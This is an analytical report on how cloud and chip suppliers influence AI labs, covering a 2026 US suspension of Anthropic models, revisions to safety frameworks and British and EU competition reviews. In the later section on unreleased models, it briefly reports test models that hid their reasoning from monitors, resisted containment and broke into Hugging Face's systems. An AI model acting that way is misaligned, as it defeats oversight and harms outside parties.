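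The next day, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how that Friday went. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, without details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the early conversations were vague and Anthropic did not recognise them as a warning. Semafor reported that Anthropic had "brushed off" the White House's concerns.

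That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it would obey the order but disagreed with it. It called the weakness narrow, said other public models could produce the same results, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. Anthropic therefore objected to the evidence and the procedure, not to the idea that officials might overrule a lab.

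Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their argument that the weakness existed in other leading models and that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers.

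The government allowed a limited group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to a copy of the letter described in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

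### How good the evidence is

Much of the reporting on Amazon's role rests on anonymous sources. The Information first reported Jassy's calls, citing two people. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News, cited one person, who said Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's Talks With U.S. Officials Led to Crackdown*, went further and attributed the government's decision to Jassy's conversations, citing "people familiar with the matter".

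Similar accounts from four outlets are stronger evidence than an account from one, but readers can't tell whether the outlets spoke to different people. Some details favour Amazon, such as the reports that it warned Anthropic promptly and that the White House call came about by chance. Herrera and Nolan cite two sources familiar with Amazon for the call, and these sources may have wanted to make the company's conduct look careful.

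Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the calls. It said that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of such discussions.

The best evidence came from Anthropic, the company with the most reason to resent the episode. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. It did not say who had given the government the report, and it did not mention Jassy.

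| Claim about June 2026 | Who supports it | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers found the weakness, and the government acted after learning of their report | Anthropic, on the record | Firm |
| Jassy discussed it with Bessent | Unnamed people, in the Journal and in Herrera and Nolan | Very likely |
| Amazon told Anthropic before it told officials | Herrera and Nolan, with no named source | Plausible, but it flatters Amazon |
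| Jassy's conversations caused the order | Unnamed people, in the Journal | Likely as a trigger, doubtful as the only cause |
| Jassy asked for the models to be restricted | None of these accounts | No evidence |
| The government tried persuasion before it set a deadline | An unnamed official, in Axios | Disputed by an Anthropic source |

Some reports misstated Jassy's position, including Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which called him a member of Anthropic's board. An organisation chart by Palazzolo for The Information, last updated on 18 May, lists seven directors, none from Amazon, and Amazon has no right to appoint one. The error matters because directors owe their company a duty of loyalty. An Anthropic director who took an unresolved problem to the government without telling colleagues might have breached that duty, but Jassy's duty was to Amazon and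 its shareholders.

### How much Jassy's warning mattered

The administration already had several reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a global telecoms company's access when the government asked.

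Amazon was one of at least five companies that raised concerns with officials on the Thursday night and the Friday, according to an Axios count cited by GeekWire. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

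Jassy's warning therefore probably affected when the government acted more than whether it wanted to. Officials who distrusted Anthropic had only general worries about its models until the call gave them a specific finding from a respected technology company, and the order came within about a day. Amazon's stake may have made the warning more convincing, since a shareholder rarely reports a fault in a product it profits from.

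Amazon did not need shares or votes to do any of this. Fable 5 was on public sale, so any skilled customer could have tested it. Few customers can get a same-day call with the Treasury secretary, but Jassy could because he runs one of the world's largest cloud companies. Amazon would have had that access even if it had never invested in Anthropic.

### Was Amazon a useful check or a harmful rival?

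There is a good case that Amazon acted as a responsible outsider should. It tested a powerful Anthropic model within days of its release and reported what it found to Anthropic, then to a government that could act. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Amazon also had a financial reason not to report the technique. Roytburg notes that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter.

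The main weakness in this case is that Amazon's finding may not have justified the alarm. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that the information was "still a long way from dangerous". Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Morris and most of the people who signed Stamos's letter do not. The new safeguard also blocks more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary coding.

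Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, told Roytburg that the normal response is to tell the affected company and let it fix the flaw. If Herrera and Nolan are right, Amazon told Anthropic first, but Anthropic had very little time to respond before Jassy spoke to officials. Herrera and Nolan also think Jassy almost certainly knew that Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms. A private warning to officials who already distrusted Anthropic was likely to have a larger effect than the same warning about another lab.

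Cynics suspect that Amazon was motivated by its rivalry with Anthropic. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases" because the two companies sell competing models. Dion Hinchcliffe of the research firm Futurum Group thought Amazon was losing the race to build the best models, so a setback for the leader would not hurt it much.

The financial case that Amazon was motivated by rivalry with Anthropic is weak. Its smaller stake in OpenAI would recover only a little of what it lost on its Anthropic shares, so to come out ahead, its own models would have had to win many of Anthropic's customers. Hinchcliffe notes that Amazon is behind in the AI race, which makes this unlikely. Google had a better financial reason to welcome the restriction.

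Amazon also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, but none of the accounts describes it threatening to withhold capacity, money or access to its marketplace. The restriction also stopped Amazon from selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers, and when the model returned on 1 July, it was available first on Anthropic's own services.

Another possible motive was to protect Amazon's relationship with the government. If officials had learned that Amazon had kept quiet about a weakness in a model on its own cloud, the company could have lost their trust and perhaps their business. The same motive would explain why Jassy did not defend Anthropic to Hegseth in March. This is an inference, since Jassy has not publicly explained his conduct, but it fits both episodes better than hostility to Anthropic does.

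### The effect on Anthropic

The June warning changed Anthropic's safety practices more than any known shareholder vote or request. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, so that officials can test them before a broad release. It also promised a large allocation of compute for government testing and research. Amazon had no formal power to demand these changes, but the government did, and it had Amazon's report when it used that power.

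Amazon influenced Anthropic through government here, although nobody has shown that Amazon wanted this result. The effect was also the opposite of the usual worry about suppliers, because Amazon's warning helped take a finished model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic was worth more at its November listing than in its May funding round, so the lasting cost to shareholders seems to have been small. The cost looked much larger at the time, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while its best public model was unavailable.

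Amazon is also helping Anthropic draft a common standard for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is, along with Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a weakness on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale might have kept the June finding from causing a shutdown. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute and compete with it, and their judgement of a weakness could one day help decide whether a rival's model stays on sale.

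## Supplier ownership and safety commitments

In June 2026 Anthropic changed its safeguards because the government had taken two of its models off the market. But a lab writes most of its safety promises itself and can rewrite them. A supplier that disliked delays might gain more by getting the lab to loosen one rule than by arguing over each release.

A lab publishes these promises in a safety framework, which lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the steps the lab will take before training or releasing such a model. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy.

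OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, as High or Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model with a High ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with a Critical ability needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets more specific thresholds. One covers a model that could stand in for the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new biological weapons. Another covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

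### Promises that affect a supplier

Many safety promises, such as testing a model before release, cost a supplier almost nothing. Others need the supplier's help or reduce its income. When a lab pauses training, its supplier loses compute sales above the lab's minimum payments, and when a lab delays a release, cloud providers lose resale fees during the delay.

The wording of a lab's promise to pause affects how easily its managers can answer a supplier that objects. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It has since made its most ambitious promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) adds in its public log of changes that it can still pause whenever it thinks appropriate. A manager could once have told an unhappy supplier that the policy required a pause, but now has to defend the pause as a decision.

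Of a lab's safety commitments, suppliers are most directly involved in protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, so its weights are stored in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and other companies. For two of its thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers reach roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can resist most attacks by leading state hackers. A lab can encrypt its weights and restrict its own staff's access to them, but it relies on the data centre's owner to control who enters the building and who maintains the machines.

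In May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It called the revision minor. If a cloud company's engineer with access to the servers counts as such an insider, Anthropic now promised less protection against that person. The problem is more serious at OpenAI, because Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI's security cannot protect any copies that Microsoft keeps.

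Amazon would lose heavily if someone stole Claude's weights, so it has good reason to help protect them. It seems more likely to argue over who pays for the extra security than to refuse to help.

Outside evaluators need less from suppliers but may see things that suppliers prefer to keep private. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators might learn how well a supplier protects the weights, but the public might not, because Anthropic allows itself to redact details about the organisations it works with from its Risk Reports, its assessments of the danger from its models.

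### Who can change the frameworks

Under Anthropic's policy as adopted in 2023, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could not veto a change, although it was due to elect most of the directors. No supplier had a vote at either stage.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research group GovAI, both the board and the trust must also give their approval when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger its model adds to what other labs' models already create.

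The current version took effect on 8 July 2026, while the trust's appointees temporarily lacked a board majority. Nobody has reported a split over it.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Changes to the safety framework go through much the same process. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no formal role in it. But the leaders who make these decisions also negotiate with suppliers, so a supplier that wanted a looser rule would already be in contact with the people who could approve it.

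Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets this law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents. Both labs can therefore withdraw promises that go beyond the law more easily than those it enforces.

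### Revisions and financings in 2025 and 2026

The table sets the main changes beside the nearest large financing.

| Date | Lab | Change | Reason the lab gave | Financing nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Added a weapons threshold and split its AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards | $3.5bn round led by the investment firm Lightspeed, March |
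| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model | Sharper focus on severe risks, clearer guidance | $40bn round led by SoftBank, March |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Left sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3 security | None beyond calling it minor | The March round |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from advice to the industry; added Risk Reports | One lab cannot make AI safe alone | $30bn round, 12 February |
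| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Clarified its AI research threshold and its freedom to pause | Readers found the wording unclear | Amazon's $5bn and Google's promise of up to $40bn, April |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Gave the trust powers over outside review | None stated | The same two investments |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised a weapons threshold | To match the threat more closely | Its May round |
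| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Published its Frontier Governance Framework | New laws | Amazon's payments; confidential listing papers, June |
| 18 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Its models were nearing the Critical level for hacking | Amazon's final $21.3bn, by the end of July |

OpenAI's April 2025 revision and Anthropic's February 2026 revision loosened safety commitments the most. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the same update as strengthening requirements for reducing severe risks.

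Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has promised only what it expects to achieve alone and treated the rest as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful lab paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the strict promise before keeping it had caused the harm it feared.

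In place of that promise, Anthropic set public goals and grades itself on them. It has met some of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards almost three months before the target date. A supplier would lose money if Anthropic had to stop work, but these goals don't commit it to stopping anything.

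### Did a supplier cause any of these changes?

No known document or witness links a revision to a supplier. No supplier appears in Anthropic's log or in either lab's published reasons. This is fairly weak evidence that suppliers had no influence, because a lab would be unlikely to publish such a reason, and its managers might loosen a rule to protect a supplier's funding without being asked.

It is also hard to tell from the dates whether suppliers influenced the revisions. Suppliers gave or promised Anthropic money in April, May and July 2026, so any revision between March and August would have fallen within a month of one of these deals. The change closest to the Amazon and Google investments, in April, tightened oversight by giving the trust more power. Anthropic's much looser February version followed a round led by GIC and Coatue, investment firms that don't sell it chips.

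Competition between labs adequately explains the two largest changes without supplier influence. Both labs that made them cited what less careful rivals might do. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has no outside supplier among its owners, but it also warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some protections only if other developers did. A lab that fears losing customers and researchers has reason to add such a clause whoever owns its shares.

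But supplier money also intensifies that competition. Amazon and Nvidia have financed both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets each lab train larger models and gives the other more reason to hurry. A supplier could therefore help weaken safety commitments without mentioning them, and no one could tell from the record of revisions how much of the competition its money caused.

### The joint review board and the test in India

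A supplier once bypassed a safety rule that it shared with a lab. Microsoft and OpenAI used to run a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of sufficiently capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but confirmed the account after the article appeared. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee, not from Altman.

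Microsoft could run the test because it had a licence to OpenAI's models and its own servers to run them on. It didn't need shares in OpenAI or have to overrule anyone. The test caused no known harm and was a single episode early in the partnership, but it shows that a joint rule gives a lab little protection when the supplier already has the model.

Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have replaced their shared review with separate ones. The terms they published in October 2025 don't mention the joint board, and refer only to "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models after AGI. OpenAI's leaders and its safety committee now decide on its releases, while Microsoft has had its own framework since February 2025. Separate reviews reduce Microsoft's say over OpenAI's releases and OpenAI's say over how Microsoft uses OpenAI's models.

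### Comparing labs by ownership

If supplier ownership weakened safety commitments, labs without supplier owners should do better on safety. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade several labs. The table shows their grades and current ownership.

| Lab | Suppliers among its owners | Grade, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, without votes | C+ |
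| OpenAI | Microsoft about 23%, Amazon about 5%, Nvidia about 3.5% | C |
| Google DeepMind | Entirely inside Google, which designs chips and runs a cloud | C− |
| xAI | Inside SpaceX, which rents out chips, since February 2026 | D |
| Meta | No supplier with a large stake | D |
| Mistral | ASML about 11% in 2025, Nvidia a smaller stake | Not graded |

The grades don't fit the theory that supplier ownership weakens safety commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, and Meta, the only graded lab that has never had a supplier as a large owner, did about as badly as xAI. This doesn't show that supplier stakes are harmless, because Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places among these five labs one time in ten even if grades had nothing to do with ownership.

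The labs also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of supplier ownership. Anthropic and OpenAI began with safety as a stated aim, and neither had a rich parent company, so both needed outside money for compute. Their origins could explain both the better grades and the supplier stakes. Meta could pay for its own data centres from advertising, and for years it published the weights of its models, which rules out some safeguards. Mistral is much smaller and works under European law. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it signed voluntary commitments that included publishing a safety framework, but the evaluation group METR did not list it in December 2025 among the twelve companies that had published one.

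Following one lab through a change of owner would be more informative than comparing six labs. xAI is the obvious candidate because it now belongs to a company that sells compute, but the merger did little to change who makes its decisions, since Elon Musk already controlled both companies.

Labs with very different owners have also had similar lapses. In 2025 Google, a supplier that owns its lab outright, released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. xAI, then a separate company, released Grok 4 more than a month before publishing its documentation. Competition to release first is a simpler explanation for both delays than ownership.

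### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Each company promised to put internal controls on its models, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later.

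Google, Nvidia and SpaceX sell or rent computing to other labs, so the accord covers some suppliers as well as their customers. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. The accord therefore leaves out the suppliers with the largest stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company's promises concern its own models, so Google has agreed to controls on Gemini but not to any limit on how it treats Anthropic.

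Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord and discussed its principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text before the lunch. The accounts rest on unnamed sources, and none describes Huang as weakening the text. But he had a part in writing commitments for Nvidia's customers, a role that no shareholder vote could have given him.

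The signatories first agreed on deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes commitments to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

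Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. So by early January it should be possible to check whether each company has an auditor, but perhaps not what the auditor found. It will also matter who the auditors are, because one that earned large fees from Amazon or Google would have a conflict of interest when judging Anthropic.

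### Unreleased models and the delays of 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two labs no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, researchers found the models difficult or impossible to contain, and some models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff told Mills they feared that the labs' own executives would choose profits over safety. Mills does not mention any supplier.

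Some staff have discussed keeping future models inside the companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose their fees for reselling those models, but Nvidia and Broadcom might lose little, because a lab using a powerful model for its own research would still need chips to run it. Stopping training would hurt all five suppliers. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down "even when it costs us". OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

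Both labs have already delayed some training. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was changing its safety practices because of the breach and because its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Amazon had paid the last of its $50 billion by then, so it had no promised money to withhold if it disliked the pause.

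On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

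Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If they had been trading near their 20 November close of $88.91, the rise added about $12 billion to the value of Amazon's stake. One morning's trading is a rough measure, and investors may have been reacting to something else in Amodei's long essay. Still, a supplier with a large stake had no obvious reason to object that day, and nobody has reported that one did.

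Six weeks also tests Anthropic's independence only mildly, because the company had just raised a lot of cash and can use the spare chips to serve customers.

Amodei also wants a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Suppliers have more reason to resist the law than Anthropic's trial, since the law would slow every lab.

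*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A long extension would further strain Anthropic's relations with its suppliers, because the chips it is leasing from Broadcom start arriving in 2027, and it will owe rent on them whether or not it has a new model to train.

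## Legal tests of influence and what regulators found

Competition authorities have read contracts and internal messages between labs and suppliers that the public has not seen. In 2024 and 2025, American officials studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. British officials examined the same three partnerships and Microsoft's much smaller deal with Mistral. Neither country blocked any of these deals. The British authority concluded that it had no power to review any of the four, although it found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

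### Levels of control in British law

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one business control of another, and British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means more than half of the votes. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy, for example by vetoing proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategic direction. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, a shareholder's move from one level to a higher one also counts as a new deal.

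Votes and board seats are the usual evidence of influence. A holder of more than 25% of the votes can normally block the special resolutions that British companies need for major changes, but a smaller stake can also give influence. In 2020 the CMA found that Amazon would gain material influence over the food delivery company Deliveroo by buying 16% of it, along with the right to appoint a director. It allowed the purchase because it did not expect competition to suffer. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic is almost as large, but it comes with no votes and no board seat.

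The CMA explained in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) that a computing or distribution contract may also give a supplier material influence if it makes the lab so dependent that the supplier can affect the lab's commercial policy. The CMA looks for exclusivity, clauses that require the supplier's consent, and limits on how the lab sells its technology. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* notes that the supplier does not need to own any shares.

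The CMA's guidance also covers financial influence, such as that of a lender that could threaten to withdraw its loans if a company did not follow a particular policy. Google's right to defer funding for Anthropic is fairly similar. The guidance also applies to a company that avoids some strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with a shareholder. In principle, the CMA could therefore take account of Anthropic's managers avoiding a delay because they expected conflict with Google, even if nobody at Google had mentioned it. The CMA would need documents or witnesses to show that this had happened.

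The dependency test is hard to predict, but the CMA has applied it less aggressively than MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* suggests. The article criticised the test as so vague that it casts suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer.

The CMA can review a deal only if it meets a turnover or market-share test as well as the material influence test. In 2024 the company being bought needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together needed to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025. A deal can now also qualify if one company has a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has some link to the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act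 after a deal closes or becomes public. It considers whether the deal harms competition only after establishing that these conditions are met.

### Mistral, Amazon and Google

Microsoft's deal with Mistral was the easiest case, and the CMA found no material influence. In February 2024 Microsoft bought €15 million of Mistral's convertible bonds, which would become less than 1% of its shares. Nvidia invested more than Microsoft in the same €120 million issue. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto. Mistral had promised to buy computing from Microsoft, but this was a fairly small part of the computing it had under contract, and it could also sell its models through Amazon and others.

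The Amazon case ended in September 2024 without a decision on whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* found that the question did not need deciding, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies did not reach the 25% share. CCIA (2024), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, had already argued that reaching that share was implausible because the CMA itself had counted over 300 competitors in developing AI models. That count is weak evidence, since a few labs could make most of the sales.

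The decision revealed that Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic on significant business issues, and that Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This notice would give Amazon an advantage over other bidders, even though it had no votes. The CMA described the terms as they stood in 2024, and they may have changed before Anthropic's listing.

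Amazon would find it harder to avoid review on the same grounds today. At $1.30 to the pound, the £100 million turnover threshold is about a third of one percent of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026, and British customers almost certainly account for more than that. The CMA has also put Amazon's share of UK cloud infrastructure at 30% to 40%, so the new one-third test might apply too. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, a question it left open in 2024.

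In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (November 2024), the CMA concluded that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no board representation, and Anthropic confirmed that, to its knowledge, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked at Google. Google could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors.

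The CMA checked these formal terms against many internal documents. It found that the companies were often in contact, mostly about technical matters, and found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. These findings are better evidence of Anthropic's independence than the share structure alone, but they are two years old and predate most of the money that Google and Anthropic have promised each other.

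The same case shows that a supplier's rights can stay hidden from regulators for more than a year. Google first signed a side letter containing its consultation rights in October 2022, but the CMA did not learn of these rights until April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

### Why Microsoft escaped review

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and now had a "high level" of it. The deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

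Microsoft therefore had good reason to admit its material influence, and did so. If that influence had begun in 2023, the CMA might have been able to review the deal that created it. The CMA had decided in 2019 not to investigate the investment because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. A supplier that invests early can gain influence before the lab is large enough to interest a regulator, and the regulator can review later increases only if they reach the next level of control.

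The CMA opened its investigation three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, because Microsoft's part in his return suggested that it might have gained more control over OpenAI. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but was not the main force behind his return. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board, and most of the pressure to reinstate him came from OpenAI's staff and executives. But the CMA wrote that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

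The CMA found stronger evidence of Microsoft's influence in OpenAI's ordinary business. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA redacted most of the details, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft refused consent or OpenAI dropped the plan. Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing also affected how OpenAI could sell its models and whether it could work with companies that used other clouds.

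OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's investigation. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. It also said that Microsoft had an incentive to use its rights over OpenAI's planned reorganisation to gain more influence. OpenAI was about to bargain with Microsoft over that reorganisation, so it had reason to exaggerate. But Microsoft later got good terms for its consent, which suggests that the complaint had some basis.

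On the other side, OpenAI had launched a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's customers, reached a deal with Apple and found new investors. In January 2025 Microsoft also gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The CMA gave particular weight to this change, which came six weeks before its decision of 5 March. It concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy, but said this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

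Microsoft had a contractual right to appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never used the right and gave it up in the 2023 agreements.

Critics quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* suspected that government pressure to put economic growth first had influenced the CMA's decision. In January 2025 the government had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The timing gives the suspicion some support, but the CMA's reasoning is sound regardless, because OpenAI did things that Microsoft would not have chosen. The critics would have a stronger case against the law itself, which left the CMA unable to act on influence it had confirmed.

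### Decisive influence in the EU

The European Commission can review a deal under EU merger law only if the deal gives the buyer lasting control, defined as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company. This is a stricter test than material influence. The usual evidence is a majority of votes, or a veto over decisions such as the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. Ordinary investor protections, such as a veto over dissolving the company, do not amount to control.

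A supplier could meet the EU test for control without a majority stake. Under the Commission's guidance, very important long-term supply contracts, or credit from a supplier, may create control if the supplier also has structural links such as shares. Amazon, Google and Broadcom each have a large contract with Anthropic and own shares in it, but a supplier would meet the test only if Anthropic also depended on it so heavily that the supplier could decide Anthropic's strategy.

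Fortune (2024) reported in May that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI because the partnership fell short of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed in June that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The Commission kept asking questions about the exclusive terms under its separate rules on anticompetitive agreements, which do not require it to show control.

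### American law on buying shares

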